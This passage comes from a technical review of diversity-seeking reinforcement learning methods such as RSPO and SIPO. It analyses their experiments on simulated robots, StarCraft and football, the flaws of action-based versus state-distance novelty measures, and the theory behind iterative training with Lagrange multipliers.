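| Medium landmark field | 1.6 | 4 |
| Hard landmark field | 1.2 | 4 |
| Escalation | 10 | 7.7 |

The descriptor for Escalation practically gives away the solutions, because it is the number of shared steps, which is exactly what distinguishes them. RSPO had to find them from the rewards alone, so its lower score there is not surprising. On the harder landmark fields, a descriptor that identified the landmarks was not enough. Zhou and colleagues noticed that PGA-MAP-Elites often stored policies before they had finished learning, especially on the hard field and in Escalation. Its best reward on the hard field averaged 0.98, while RSPO's averaged 1.30, the full reward for the smallest landmark. Some of its ten Escalation policies may also have been only partly trained.

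This comparison supports using a descriptor when the differences between solutions are known and easy to measure. Zhou and colleagues could not design a good descriptor for Monster-Hunt, the robots or StarCraft, where solutions differ in how behaviour unfolds over time.

### Ways of walking

The robot experiments used four simulated bodies, with five policies per method and three seeds. With RSPO, the two-legged half-cheetah ran normally, on its front leg as if in a handstand, or upside down. The one-legged hopper hopped normally, crouched before each jump, took small steps, or moved on its knee. The walker ran, jumped, or took long strides, and the humanoid took tiny steps, took long strides, or used its arms for balance. Zhou and colleagues report that the other methods often produced very similar movements, but they don't count the distinct gaits for any method.

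They did measure population diversity over all five policies, with 1 again the maximum.

| Robot | Restarts | Best other method | RSPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 0.033 | 0.275 | 0.359 |
| Hopper | 0.418 | 0.674 | 0.989 |
| Walker2d | 0.188 | 0.669 | 0.955 |
| Humanoid | 0.965 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

RSPO's lead is clearest on the walker. On the half-cheetah, it leads DvD by 0.084, about half of DvD's standard deviation across seeds. On the humanoid, even restarts score close to the maximum, so scores there don't distinguish the methods.

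Zhou and colleagues argue that the results support training in sequence, because PBT-CE used the same cross-entropy measure and still scored lower on three of the robots. But PBT-CE also lacked the filter, and its bonus had a weight of only 0.001. The comparison therefore cannot separate the benefit of training in sequence from that of filtering.

### Winning battles in different ways

In the strategy game StarCraft, each trained agent controls one unit and sees only part of the battlefield. On the easier of two maps, two marines fight one Zealot, which can attack only at close range. On the harder map, two colossi, large walkers that can climb cliffs, face 64 small, fast enemies. The researchers trained four policies per map with each method and counted how many looked different.

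| Method | Easier map | Harder map |
|---|---|---|
| Restarts | 2 | 2 |
| DIPG | 2 | 2 |
| PBT-CE | 3 | 2 |
| TrajDiv | 1 | 3 |
| RSPO | 4 | 4 |

On the harder map, RSPO ran for two more rounds and found six strategies in six rounds. In the first, both colossi stay together on the left and fire at the enemies as they arrive. The second is the same, but on the right. In the third, the colossi stand on the cliff and shoot at distant enemies, which wander below and become separated. In the fourth, they retreat to a corner and limit contact. In the fifth, one colossus blocks a mountain pass and draws the attack while the other shoots from behind it. In the sixth, one walks along the cliff so that its pursuers have to run around, while the other shoots enemies from a distance.

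The count is five if left and right are treated as the same plan. Together, the other methods found five of the six strategies, missing only the shooting from the cliff that splits up the enemy. On the easier map, they found all four of RSPO's strategies. So RSPO reached few strategies that other training methods could not. Its advantage was collecting them in one short sequence, while each of the other methods kept finding the same strategies again.

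The strategy counts are not entirely reliable. Zhou and colleagues credit restarts with two strategies on the harder map in one table, attacks from the left and right, but with only one in another, where they describe the restarted policies as visually identical. Counting mirror images as one strategy would not explain the difference, because they list the same two attacks for PBT-CE and credit it with two in both tables. The second table may come from different runs, but the paper does not explain the discrepancy. The researchers did the counting themselves and report no check by independent viewers, so a difference of one strategy between methods means little. RSPO leads restarts by more than one strategy whichever count is used. Fu and colleagues later extended the comparison to simulated football.

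### The price in return

On the robots, later policies generally earned less. The table gives the average return over three seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Round | Half-Cheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2343 (882) | 1741 (56) | 1668 (284) | 3146 (26) |
| 2 | 1790 (950) | 1690 (29) | 1627 (228) | 3148 (140) |
| 3 | 1710 (1394) | 1428 (322) | 1258 (538) | 3118 (84) |
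| 4 | 859 (498) | 1349 (275) | 1275 (342) | 3072 (76) |
| 5 | 1194 (640) | 841 (296) | 1040 (318) | 2707 (860) |

The first round is ordinary PPO, so it shows what training achieves without a constraint. By the fifth round, the average had fallen by 52% on the hopper, 49% on the half-cheetah, 38% on the walker and 14% on the humanoid. (The absolute scores are not comparable with those in other papers, because Zhou and colleagues used a small network and fixed every run at 512 steps.)

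With three seeds, some of these falls are much more certain than others. The hopper's loss of 900 is several times the variation between seeds, but the half-cheetah's loss of 1149 is less than the standard deviation in its third round alone. The humanoid's average hardly changed for four rounds, and then the spread between seeds jumped to 860. Two seeds near 3200 and one near 1700 would give almost exactly the published average and spread, so the fall may reflect one failed run rather than a general decline.

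Return also doesn't fully measure how well the humanoid walks. The Farama Foundation's documentation for this simulated robot, *Humanoid*, gives the goal as walking forward as fast as possible without falling over. If staying upright earns much of the reward, a policy that balances with its arms and barely moves forward could still score well.

Win rates in StarCraft did not decline steadily from one policy to the next. All four policies on the easier map won every test battle. On the harder map, the six policies won 32, 27, 31, 32, 28 and 32 of 32 battles. But a win rate is capped at 100% and does not distinguish a comfortable win from a narrow one, whereas a robot that runs more slowly always scores less. This difference in scoring may explain part of the contrast between the two domains.

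In the grid games, later rounds earned more reward than the first. In Monster-Hunt, the first round produced a policy that only collected apples, and policies that chased the monster came later. Sun and colleagues' constraint had also raised the hopper's average return. But in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO found a good way of hopping at the start, which left less room to improve the return.

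### Why the later robots did worse

Zhou and colleagues expect returns to fall when earlier rounds have found the best solutions. Running upside down, for example, may be a true local optimum that is slower than running normally. The decline would then be a property of the task, and a search for the best remaining solution in each round should produce it. The order of the averages mostly fits this explanation.

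A later policy could also be a boundary solution, such as a normal gait with just enough distortion to pass the novelty test. Each new reference adds another boundary where training can stop. High acceptance rates late in training do not rule this out, since the boundary solution in the ten-step example also passes every test.

Alternatively, the later policies may have needed more training. Each update on the robots used 16,384 steps, or 32 complete runs. If the filter rejects 90% of them, only about three runs train the robot to move forward, and the others train it only to act differently. If every round has the same budget, a long search for runs that pass, like the humanoid's under a high threshold, leaves less time to improve the new gait. The large differences between seeds would also fit this explanation.

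The published averages are compatible with all of these explanations, and returns may have declined for different reasons on different robots. Continuing to train each finished policy on the task reward alone would help separate the explanations. If neither the gait nor the return changed much, the policy was probably at a local optimum. If the return rose as the gait reverted to an earlier one, that would point to a boundary solution. If the return rose but the gait stayed the same, that would suggest too little training. Tang and colleagues take a similar step in RPG, where they continue training the best candidate in the original game because a strategy learned under altered rewards may not be stable under the original ones. Zhou and colleagues report no such test for RSPO.

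## 2022 to 2023: how policies pass the novelty test without changing strategy

A round can fail because training never leaves an earlier solution, as when RSPO without its intrinsic reward kept to apple-eating in Monster-Hunt. The novelty test worked there, because the policy was still following the old strategy. In other cases a policy passes the test even though anyone watching would still see the old strategy. The fault then lies in the diversity measure, which gives a high score to a difference that doesn't amount to a change of strategy. More exploration can help a policy that is stuck, but it can't correct the measure.

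The training objective itself can favor these trivially different solutions. Each round searches for the policy with the highest return among those with D ≥ δ. Suppose the old strategy has a return of 1 and the best alternative has a return of 0.9. If a policy can keep the old strategy and reach δ through changes that don't affect the outcome, its return is still 1, so it is the correct solution to the problem as stated.

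A trivially different policy is also harder to detect than a boundary solution. Further training without the constraint would expose a boundary solution, but it would not move a trivially different policy, which already earns the full return.

### Population diversity and its ceiling

Some of the clearest evidence comes from population diversity, the score that Zhou and colleagues used for their simulated robots. Parker-Holder, Pacchiano and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning*, introduced it for DvD. They describe a policy π by a list φ(π) of the actions it takes in a sample of states. The similarity of two policies is then

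k(πᵢ, πⱼ) = exp( −‖φ(πᵢ) − φ(πⱼ)‖² / 2l² )

which is 1 if the lists are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The length l sets how quickly it falls. For M policies, these similarities fill a square table K with M rows, and population diversity is its determinant, det K. With two policies, the table has 1 on the diagonal and k in the other two places, so

det K = 1 − k²

The determinant is zero whenever two policies act identically, however different the others are, but an average of pairwise distances can still be large. In one of the paper's examples, a small task has five optimal policies, corresponding to the four corners and the centre of a square. Replacing the centre policy with a second copy of a corner policy loses a solution and reduces the determinant to zero, yet it raises the sum of the pairwise distances from 19.3 to 20.5.

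This protects against exact copies, but two networks trained from different seeds are almost never exact copies. Suppose two such networks carry out the same strategy and their actions differ by 0.1 in every entry of the list, with l = 1. If the list has 100 entries, the squared distance is 1, the similarity is 0.61 and the score is 0.63. With 1,000 entries, the squared distance is 10 and the score rises to 0.99995, only because the list is longer. Setting l² to the length of the list, as Fu and colleagues did when they ran DvD, gives a score of 0.01 in both cases. The score therefore means little unless l is known. When Zhou and colleagues tested RSPO's settings on the humanoid, they made the denominator ten times larger so that the differences between scores would be visible.

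They also computed population diversity on the harder StarCraft map and compared it with the number of strategies they could see.

| Method | Population diversity | Strategies seen |
|---|---|---|
| RSPO | 1.000 | 4 |
| DvD | 1.000 | 3 |
| PBT-CE | 1.000 | 2 |
| Restarts | 0.981 | 1 |

The score cannot distinguish two strategies from four, and it is almost as high for one. Four restarted policies scored 0.981, although the researchers describe them as visually identical. If all pairs among the four were equally similar, that score would correspond to a similarity of only about 0.06 per pair. Another count in the paper says that restarts found two strategies, but even then 0.981 would be too close to the maximum.

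Zhou and colleagues suggest that small tactical habits explain this. One unit attacks and then moves, while another moves and then attacks. Both alternate between shooting and stepping back, so a viewer cannot tell them apart, but their action probabilities are very different at each step.

The researchers' adaptation of the score may also have contributed. Parker-Holder and colleagues designed it for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities. StarCraft units choose from a list of actions, so Zhou and colleagues used the logarithms of the action probabilities instead. If one policy gives an action a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.0001, both will hardly ever take it, but the logarithms differ by 4.6. Such differences could push the score to its ceiling without visibly affecting the battle.

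Zhou and colleagues concluded that training should not maximise population diversity in StarCraft. The determinant is still used elsewhere. *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restates it with similarities between 0 and 1, so it has the same upper limit.

### What a measure can compare

Fu and colleagues sort diversity measures by what they compare. Below, qᵢ is the state occupancy of policy i, the distribution of states the policy visits.

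| Kind of measure | What it computes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Action-based | The average difference between πᵢ(· \| s) and πⱼ(· \| s) over a set of states s | RSPO's cross-entropy, population diversity |
| State-occupancy | The difference between the distributions qᵢ and qⱼ | DIPG, when it compares only states |
| State-distance | The average of g(d(s, s′)) over pairs of states, with s from qᵢ and s′ from qⱼ | The measures that Fu and colleagues propose |

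Here d is a distance between two states and g is an increasing function that rescales it. The measure also needs a rule for pairing the states. The *earth mover's distance*, or Wasserstein distance, uses the pairing with the smallest total.

Not every measure fits these classes. Some methods for cooperative games measure how different two policies are by how badly they play together, but a policy can raise this score by sabotaging its partner. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) had already observed that reinforcement learning lacked a consistent definition of diversity.

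### Five paths across a grid

Fu and colleagues compare the three kinds of measure on a five-by-five grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right. It can move only right or down, so every path takes eight steps and all are equally good. Paths 1 and 2 both zigzag along the diagonal, and path 3 follows the boundary. Most people would say paths 1 and 2 are similar and path 3 is different.

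| Measure | Paths 1 and 2 (both diagonal) | Paths 1 and 3 (diagonal and boundary) |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between trajectories | log 2 | log 2 |
| Share of decisions on which the policies disagree | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Norm of the difference in actions | √7 | 1 |
| Norm of the difference in positions | 2√2 | 2√6 |
| Earth mover's distance between the squares visited | 5.7 | 11.3 |

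The first four measures are action-based. The KL divergence and RSPO's cross-entropy are infinite for both pairs because each policy makes moves that the other gives zero probability. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each policy with the average of the two, reaches its maximum of log 2 whenever neither policy can produce the other's trajectory. So none of these three measures can rank the pairs.

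The share of disagreements ranks them backwards. Paths 1 and 2 together involve 16 decisions, and the policies disagree on eight of them, because one goes right where the other goes down. Paths 1 and 3 disagree only at the starting square, which counts once for each path and gives 2/16. A single different move at the start sends the agent along a completely different route. The norm of the difference in actions has the same fault. (With the vectors that Fu and colleagues assign to the two moves, its values should be √14 and √2, but the order would not change.)

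The last two rows use distances between squares and give the expected order. The values for the two diagonal paths follow if the agents are one diagonal square apart (a distance of √2) at four steps and on the same square at the others. The norm is then √(4 × 2) = 2√2, and the total distance is 4√2, about 5.7.

The backward ranking depends partly on an arbitrary choice. The comparison on path 3 requires knowing what policy 1 would do on squares it never visits, and Fu and colleagues assume that it would make the same moves as policy 3. A different assumption could have made the 1/8 much larger. This weakens the example somewhat, but it also shows a problem with action-based measures. When a new policy reaches unfamiliar states, RSPO's score depends on the action probabilities of a reference network that may never have trained on them.

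*Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares action distributions only in states that its learned policies visit, so that irrelevant states don't affect the comparison. However, one policy may often visit a state that the other has never visited.

Paths 3, 4 and 5 illustrate the weakness of state-occupancy measures. Paths 3 and 4 both stay near the upper edge of the grid, while path 5 goes elsewhere. Path 3 shares no squares with path 4 or path 5, apart from the two ends. A measure based only on overlap therefore rates paths 4 and 5 as equally far from path 3, although most people would say path 5 is further.

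Fu and colleagues put DIPG in this class, which seems slightly unfair because its Gaussian kernel depends on distance. DIPG can therefore rank nearby paths, although its score flattens out for distant ones. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) also uses a kernel to make state occupancy reflect similarity, but does so to measure how widely a single policy's states are spread. The distinction between comparing occupancies and comparing distances is thus less sharp than the classification suggests.

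### Actions that change nothing

The grid is artificial, but Fu and colleagues describe the same problem in Google Research Football, a simulated game in which a method may control all eleven players on a team. In their example, a player far behind the attack takes no part in it. If that player starts choosing actions at random, the team attacks exactly as before, but an action-based measure can give the new policy a high diversity score.

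Under RSPO's negative log-likelihood, an idle player's random actions could greatly raise a new policy's novelty score. Suppose each player has ten actions, and the reference policy's idle player stands still with probability 0.91 and takes each of the other nine actions with probability 0.01. An idle player that follows the reference policy adds an average of 0.50 to the score per step. One that chooses evenly among all ten actions adds 4.15, which raises the score by about 365 over 100 steps. A pass that changes the whole attack, and to which the reference gave a probability of 0.01, adds only 4.6, because the score depends on how unlikely each action was under the reference policy and not on its consequences.

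*Duplicate actions*, which are listed separately but have the same effect, create a similar loophole. If the reference policy nearly always uses one of them, a new policy can use the other and earn a high novelty score for identical play. Fu and colleagues blame duplicates for the nearly identical football policies that cross-entropy produced in one of their experiments. An experimenter could change the task's rewards to discourage idle actions, but would have to do this separately for each game.

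The ten-step example has the same weakness, since three upward steps into a wall pass the test as easily as three towards a landmark. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more generally that more randomness in actions does not guarantee meaningful diversity. Researchers have continued to use action-based scores. *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024) measures a team's variety by the average Wasserstein distance between its members' action distributions. It compares teammates rather than successive policies, but a player whose actions have no effect could also raise this score.

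### Comparing the states instead

Measuring the distance between states removes these loopholes because actions then count only through the states they lead to. Duplicate actions lead to the same state, so they add no distance. The idle player stays in nearly the same place whatever it does. Two StarCraft units that alternate shooting and stepping back in opposite order remain close to each other throughout the battle.

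Fu and colleagues tested this on a version of their method that measures distances between states with a Gaussian kernel. They added every player's action to the state before measuring, then counted the different strategies among the four policies trained in each run.

| Football task | Distance between states | With actions added |
|---|---|---|
| Three attackers against one defender and a goalkeeper | 3.0 | 3.0 |
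| Counter-attack, eleven players | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Corner kick, eleven players | 2.7 | 1.0 |

In the corner task, all four policies ended up with the same strategy. This loss of diversity appeared only with eleven players, where more actions make no difference. Because the rest of the method stayed the same, this is better evidence against using actions to measure novelty than a comparison between separate algorithms would be, although the counts come from only a few training runs.

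A state-distance measure ignores actions that have no effect, but it still counts changes that are irrelevant to the strategy. If the idle player ran in circles instead of standing still, for example, its position would keep changing and the distance between states would grow, even though the attack would be the same.

Fu and colleagues encountered a form of this problem when they evaluated their football policies. They first used state entropy, an estimate of how widely a set of policies spreads over the possible states, and found that it sometimes measured "fake diversity". On the counter-attack task, for example, four policies from their own method used four different passing patterns but had an entropy of 0.0378, lower than the 0.0397 for four policies from ordinary restarts that kept passing to the same player. Changes in where players stood could affect the estimate more than an extra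 pass between neighbouring players.

They switched to comparing the order in which players received the ball, which is specific to football and would be useless for a walking robot. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) also relies on features chosen for the task, such as a trajectory's length or its sequence of checkpoints. It counts how often each value occurs and compares the resulting histograms.

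### Irrelevant features, units and pixels

Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can fail when the state includes many irrelevant features, because training may then produce policies that differ only in those features. They compare this to the "noisy TV" problem, in which an agent that seeks novelty stares at a screen of random images. To avoid it, they select which features the measure uses. In StarCraft they used only the state of the team's own units, and in football they used the positions and velocities of the attackers and the ball. Selecting features requires much less knowledge than designing a full behaviour descriptor, but a person still has to decide which differences can count.

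The features also need a common scale. Suppose a StarCraft state records positions as fractions of the map's width and health in points from 0 to 100. A position difference of half the map's width adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while a health difference of ten points adds 100. If the experimenter rescales health to run from 0 to 1, the same health difference adds only 0.01. The choice of scale therefore determines whether a new position or a few lost health points will satisfy the constraint.

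The kernel's width also matters. Fu and colleagues tried several widths and found that a variance of 0.02 worked well. At this setting, the similarity of two states is 0.78 at a distance of 0.1, 0.11 at 0.3 and 0.002 at 0.5. Increasing the distance further barely changes the similarity, much as it barely changes population diversity.

The threshold also varies between tasks. For a version of the measure that uses a trained network, δ ranged from 0.004 in one football task to 0.2 on the harder StarCraft map. To set δ, the researchers trained two policies without a constraint, measured the distance between them and multiplied it by a factor, usually 1.2 or 1.4. This works if the two policies follow the same strategy, because the threshold then lies just above the ordinary variation within a strategy. If they find different strategies, the threshold may be far too high.

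Differences in the starting layout can also obscure differences in strategy, as they probably did for DIPG on the field with randomly placed landmarks. A distance between states has the same problem unless the features describe positions relative to the landmarks.

Strategies are harder to compare from images. Pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of whether a robot is walking differently, since a small camera shift can change most of the pixels. Fu and colleagues mostly assume that the state already lists objects and their properties. Their trained network can learn which parts of the input distinguish two policies, and they tested it in three ways.

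- In the football task with three attackers, they gave it all 115 numbers in the game's observation. It still found an average of 3.0 strategies among four policies, the same as with the selected features.
- In the same task, random noise in the input left the average at 3.0.
- On a simulated humanoid, they gave it the four most recent camera images, each 84 pixels by 84. The average difference between the policies' joint forces was 0.62, compared with 0.71 when it used the robot's state and 0.53 for the best rival method.

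The image result is encouraging, but it comes from three training runs of a single robot, and the scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. The noise test is weaker than it looks because random noise has the same distribution whatever the policy does, so no policy can use it to appear different. A stronger test would use a feature that the policy can control but that doesn't matter, such as the position of the circling player.

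*AutoQD* (2025) uses a richer description of each policy, its occupancy of state–action pairs. Under standard assumptions, different policies have different occupancies, so the description is complete. It therefore also includes the idle player's random actions, and someone still has to decide which differences matter.

### Learning the measure from people

People often can't define a strategy but can say which of several behaviours look alike. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Diversity from Human Feedback*, use such judgements to train a behaviour descriptor. A person sees three trajectories and picks the most similar pair and the most different pair. A neural network turns each trajectory into a short list of numbers, and the similarity of two lists gives the predicted similarity of the trajectories. If s₁₂ and s₁₃ are the predicted similarities of two pairs, the model's probability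 that a person will find the first pair more alike is

exp(λs₁₂) / ( exp(λs₁₂) + exp(λs₁₃) )

where λ sets how sharply the probability responds to the difference. Training raises this probability for the answers that people gave.

The experiments used four simulated robots and 25,000 sets of three trajectories. A program, rather than a person, answered each question by comparing the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground. The researchers checked how often the descriptor picked both pairs correctly. Three pairs can be ranked in six ways, so guessing would succeed about 17% of the time.

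| Robot | Autoencoder, no judgements | Trained on judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 17% | 56% |
| Walker2D | 25% | 66% |
| Ant | 37% | 72% |
| Humanoid | 25% | 31% |

The autoencoder, which learned only to reproduce the trajectories, did no better than guessing on the half-cheetah. This is good evidence that a descriptor learned from data alone can miss the differences a person cares about. The descriptor trained on judgements did much better on three robots, but it was still wrong in more than a quarter of cases on each.

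Wang and colleagues then used the descriptors in MAP-Elites, which keeps the best policy for each type of behaviour. They scored the resulting collections on both quality and variety, using the true foot-contact times. Searching directly with those contact times gave scores two to three times as high as searching with the learned descriptor.

Real people would also answer less consistently than the program. At ten seconds a question, 25,000 questions would take them about 69 hours.

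In *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ask the simpler question of which of two solutions is more like a third. They keep asking as the search proceeds because the first solutions are random and mostly poor, so a measure learned only from them is unlikely to describe the better ones that appear later. They report that their method matches hand-designed measures on standard robotics and reinforcement learning tasks.

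Such updates would matter even more in sequential training, because every successful round produces behaviour that the measure has not yet been trained on. Both groups tested their measures with MAP-Elites rather than as a constraint on successive policies. A policy trained to satisfy a learned measure might also exploit the measure's errors, as earlier policies exploited duplicate actions, but neither group tested for this.

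## State-distance learning: how SIPO works and what it found

Fu and colleagues built their state-distance measures into a training method called State-based Intrinsic-reward Policy Optimization (SIPO). Like RSPO, SIPO trains one policy per round, but it measures novelty by the states a policy visits. It enforces the novelty threshold with weights that change during training, whereas RSPO filters single trajectories. Fu and colleagues justify training in sequence partly with a theorem about how much return a greedy search can lose.

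### The same return at half the threshold

Suppose three solutions lie on a line at −0.5, 0 and 0.5, with returns of 0.95, 1 and 0.95, and every other policy earns nothing. The experimenter wants two policies at least δ = 1 apart. Joint training can choose the outer two, for a total return of 1.9. Iterative learning takes the middle one first because it has the highest return. Both outer solutions are then too close to it, so the second policy earns nothing and the total is 1.

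Lowering the threshold to 0.5 lets round two take either outer solution, which raises the total to 1.95. According to the theorem, iterative learning with threshold δ/2 always achieves a total at least as high as that of the best set of M policies joint training could find with threshold δ. Fu and colleagues prove this by contradiction, but their idea also gives a direct proof.

1. Take the best joint set and number its policies from the highest return to the lowest.
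2. In round k, iterative learning has k − 1 reference policies. Each one excludes every policy closer to it than δ/2.
3. No reference can exclude two members of the joint set. If it did, both would lie less than δ/2 from it. By the triangle inequality (a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route), they would then be less than δ apart, which the joint set does not allow.
4. The k − 1 references therefore exclude at most k − 1 of the first k joint policies, so at least one of these k is still available.
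5. Round k takes the best available policy. Its return is at least that of the joint policy still available, and so at least that of joint policy number k.
6. Adding up the M rounds gives the result.

A smaller reduction is not always enough. With a threshold of 0.51 in the example, the outer solutions are still too close to the middle one, so the total is again 1.

The guarantee covers return but not variety, since the two policies in the example end up 0.5 apart instead of 1. Halving a useful threshold usually makes it too low. Half of Fu and colleagues' usual threshold, for example, is only 0.6 or 0.7 times the distance between two similar policies, so a repeat of the same strategy could pass. Equivalently, the theorem guarantees that iterative learning with a useful threshold δ matches joint training with threshold 2δ, a stricter problem whose best total return may be much lower.

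### What the proof needs

Step 3 needs a diversity measure that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. The distance between the points where two policies finish meets both requirements. So does the two-metre hockey rule of Fuchs and colleagues, if shots of different types count as infinitely far apart. RSPO's cross-entropy is not symmetric. Neither is the action difference that Sun and colleagues used, because it averages over the states that the new policy visits.

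The maximum mean discrepancy obeys the triangle inequality, but DIPG uses its square, which can violate it. For points on a line, for example, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, while the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. The theorem still holds for a squared distance if the experimenter divides the threshold by four instead of two.

Step 5 assumes that each round finds the best permitted policy. If every round comes within ε of the best, the guaranteed total falls by at most Mε. But policy-gradient training can stop far below the best, as when RSPO without its intrinsic reward kept to eating apples in Monster-Hunt. The theorem compares the two problems as stated, so it doesn't show which one a real training run will solve better.

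Fu and colleagues also argue that the iterative problem is easier to solve than the joint one. They consider a simplified case in which each policy is a single number and returns are linear, so the computation needed to find the best answer grows faster than the square of the number of constraints. If it grew with the cube, training ten policies jointly under 45 constraints would take about 91,000 units of computation, while training them one at a time, with 0 to 9 constraints per round, would take about 2,000 in total. The analogy is loose, because the requirement that two policies differ by at least δ, |x − y| ≥ δ, is not a linear constraint, but joint training does have to satisfy many more constraints at once.

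### Weights that rise until the constraint holds

SIPO enforces its constraints with *Lagrange multipliers*, which are weights that rise while the policy breaks a constraint and fall once the policy satisfies it. Each reference policy πⱼ has a multiplier λⱼ, and the objective is

J(π) + Σ λⱼ · ( D(π, πⱼ) − δ )

The policy moves to raise this quantity, and the multipliers move to lower it:

λⱼ ← λⱼ + η · ( δ − D(π, πⱼ) ), kept between 0 and a cap Λ

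where η is the multipliers' learning rate.

The earlier one-parameter example, with an old optimum at x = 0, a dip at x = 1 and a new optimum at x = 2, shows the benefit of multipliers. No fixed bonus could both carry every run over the dip and leave the answer at 2. Now suppose the constraint is |x| ≥ 1.5 and a run starts at x = 0.8 with the multiplier λ at 0. At first x moves back towards 0, but λ keeps rising while the constraint is broken and pushes x outwards again. Once λ passes 2, x crosses the dip. Beyond x = 1.5, λ falls, and when it reaches zero only the task return remains, so x settles at 2 with the full return of 1.

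If the cap Λ were 1, the run would stop at x = 0.5 on the old hill, because the multiplier could never grow large enough to push it across the dip.

The multiplier's final value also shows whether the constraint still affects the solution. Under the constraint |x| ≥ 2.5, x settles at 2.5 and λ at 1, because the constraint is still keeping x away from the peak. A multiplier of zero means that the constraint no longer affects the policy. Checking these values would identify boundary solutions with little extra computation, although sampling noise would make them less clear than in this example.

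A round of SIPO works as follows.

1. Start a new policy with random parameters and set every multiplier to zero.
2. Run the policy and collect a batch of trajectories.
3. Give each visited state a novelty reward against each reference, using states saved from that reference's runs.
4. Multiply each novelty reward by its multiplier, add them up, scale the sum and add it to the task reward.
5. Raise or lower each multiplier according to the novelty just measured.
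6. Update the policy with PPO and return to step 2.

When the round ends, the researchers save states from the finished policy's runs for later comparisons.

Sun and colleagues had objected that a novelty bonus hinders a new policy while it is still learning the task. A multiplier that starts at zero avoids this problem as long as the constraint holds. Fu and colleagues also found, as Sun and colleagues had described, that a second policy trained with no constraint gradually became less novel relative to the first as it learned.

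The policy and the multipliers have separate learning rates. The convergence proof requires the policy to change much more slowly than the multipliers, so that they can adjust before it has changed much. In the football and StarCraft experiments, the rates were 0.0005 for the policy and 0.1 for the multipliers, and the multipliers were capped at 10. The experimenter must also scale the novelty rewards so that neither they nor the task reward dominates. If the scale is too large, the policy oscillates around the boundary D = δ, and if it is too small, the policies do not become diverse.

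SIPO constrains the average over a policy's runs, so a policy can pass even if half of its runs repeat the old solution. RSPO's filter protects against this.

### Two rewards for unfamiliar states

A state-distance measure has no direct gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, because it depends on the states the policy visits and not on its action probabilities. Fu and colleagues therefore write D as a sum of rewards for the states in a run, so that ordinary policy gradients can increase it. They propose two versions. In both, H is the length of a run and s′ is a state drawn from the reference policy's runs.

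The RBF version uses a Gaussian kernel (a radial basis function, or RBF):

r(s) = −(1/H) · E[ exp( −‖s − s′‖² / 2σ² ) ]

A state close to where the reference usually goes receives a penalty of up to 1/H, and a state far from all of the reference's states receives almost none.

The Wasserstein version trains a neural network f to give high scores to the new policy's states and low scores to the reference's:

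r(s) = (1/H) · ( f(s) − E[ f(s′) ] )

The network's output may differ between two inputs by at most the distance between them. Otherwise, the network could make any difference look arbitrarily large. Under this limit, the largest possible gap between the two average scores equals the Wasserstein distance between the sets of states. If the reference stays at 0 on a line and the new policy stays at 3, the best network is f(s) = s and the distance is 3. If the new policy stayed at 6, the distance would be 6. The reward therefore keeps growing with distance, while the Gaussian penalty soon falls to almost zero and no longer drives the policies apart. Fu and colleagues enforce the limit approximately by keeping every weight of the network between −0.01 and 0.01.

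Each input to these formulas is a stack of the four most recent states, so the measure can also detect differences in movement. The network that predicts future rewards has one output for the task and one for each reference, which helps because a single prediction of the weighted sum would go out of date whenever a multiplier changed.

Only the Wasserstein version fits the half-threshold theorem. The largest gap over a fixed class of functions is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, as long as the class includes the negative of each function. Restricting the weights changes the class, but the gap keeps both properties. The theorem would therefore apply if training always found the best f, but in practice f is still being trained while the policy changes.

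The RBF measure does not satisfy the triangle inequality. Suppose policies A and B stay 0.1 apart and C stays far from both. With the variance of 0.02 that Fu and colleagues recommend, D(A, B) is −0.78 and the other two distances are almost zero, so D(A, B) + D(B, C) is less than D(A, C).

The formula in the RBF version never gives a positive value, but the thresholds Fu and colleagues list for it are all positive, from 0.001 to 0.03. If both are taken literally, no policy could satisfy the constraint, so every multiplier would rise towards its cap and SIPO would end up as a bonus with a fixed weight. The researchers also normalise the novelty rewards during training, which may account for the positive thresholds, but the paper does not explain how the normalisation relates to them.

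### What the convergence proof covers

Fu and colleagues prove that SIPO converges to an *ε-stationary point*, roughly a policy that no small change can improve at a rate much above ε. They assume that J lies between 0 and 1 and that the objective varies smoothly with the policy, with its value changing at a rate of at most ζ and its slope at a rate of at most l. The number of updates needed is then of the order of

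l³ζ²Λ²C₁/ε⁶ + l³Λ²C₂/ε⁴

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the starting point. Halving ε multiplies the first term by 64.

The cap Λ keeps the multipliers bounded, which the proof requires, but it also lets the policy violate constraints slightly. If some policy satisfies every constraint, the best solution of the capped problem misses each threshold by at most 1/Λ. A larger shortfall would lower the objective by more than 1 once its multiplier reached the cap, and since returns lie between 0 and 1, no gain in return could make up for that. The experiments use a cap of 10, which allows a shortfall of 0.1. Of the thresholds listed for football and StarCraft, only the 0.2 used with the Wasserstein version on the harder StarCraft map is larger than that. The comparison is rough because normalising the rewards changes the units, but the bound probably guaranteed little in most of these experiments.

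A stationary point also need not be a new solution. In the single-parameter example with a cap of 1, the run stops at x = 0.5, which is a stationary point even though it breaks the constraint |x| ≥ 1.5. A higher cap solves that case, but a neural network could also reach a point where no small change increases its novelty. The half-threshold theorem requires the best permitted policy in every round, but the convergence proof guarantees only a stationary one, so the two results together do not guarantee that SIPO finds M good and distinct policies.

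The bound has no term for sampling noise and assumes D is known, but in the Wasserstein version the network that estimates D is still being trained. The proof is nonetheless a useful check that adjusting multipliers and policy together is sound under ideal conditions.

### Landmarks, humanoids and StarCraft

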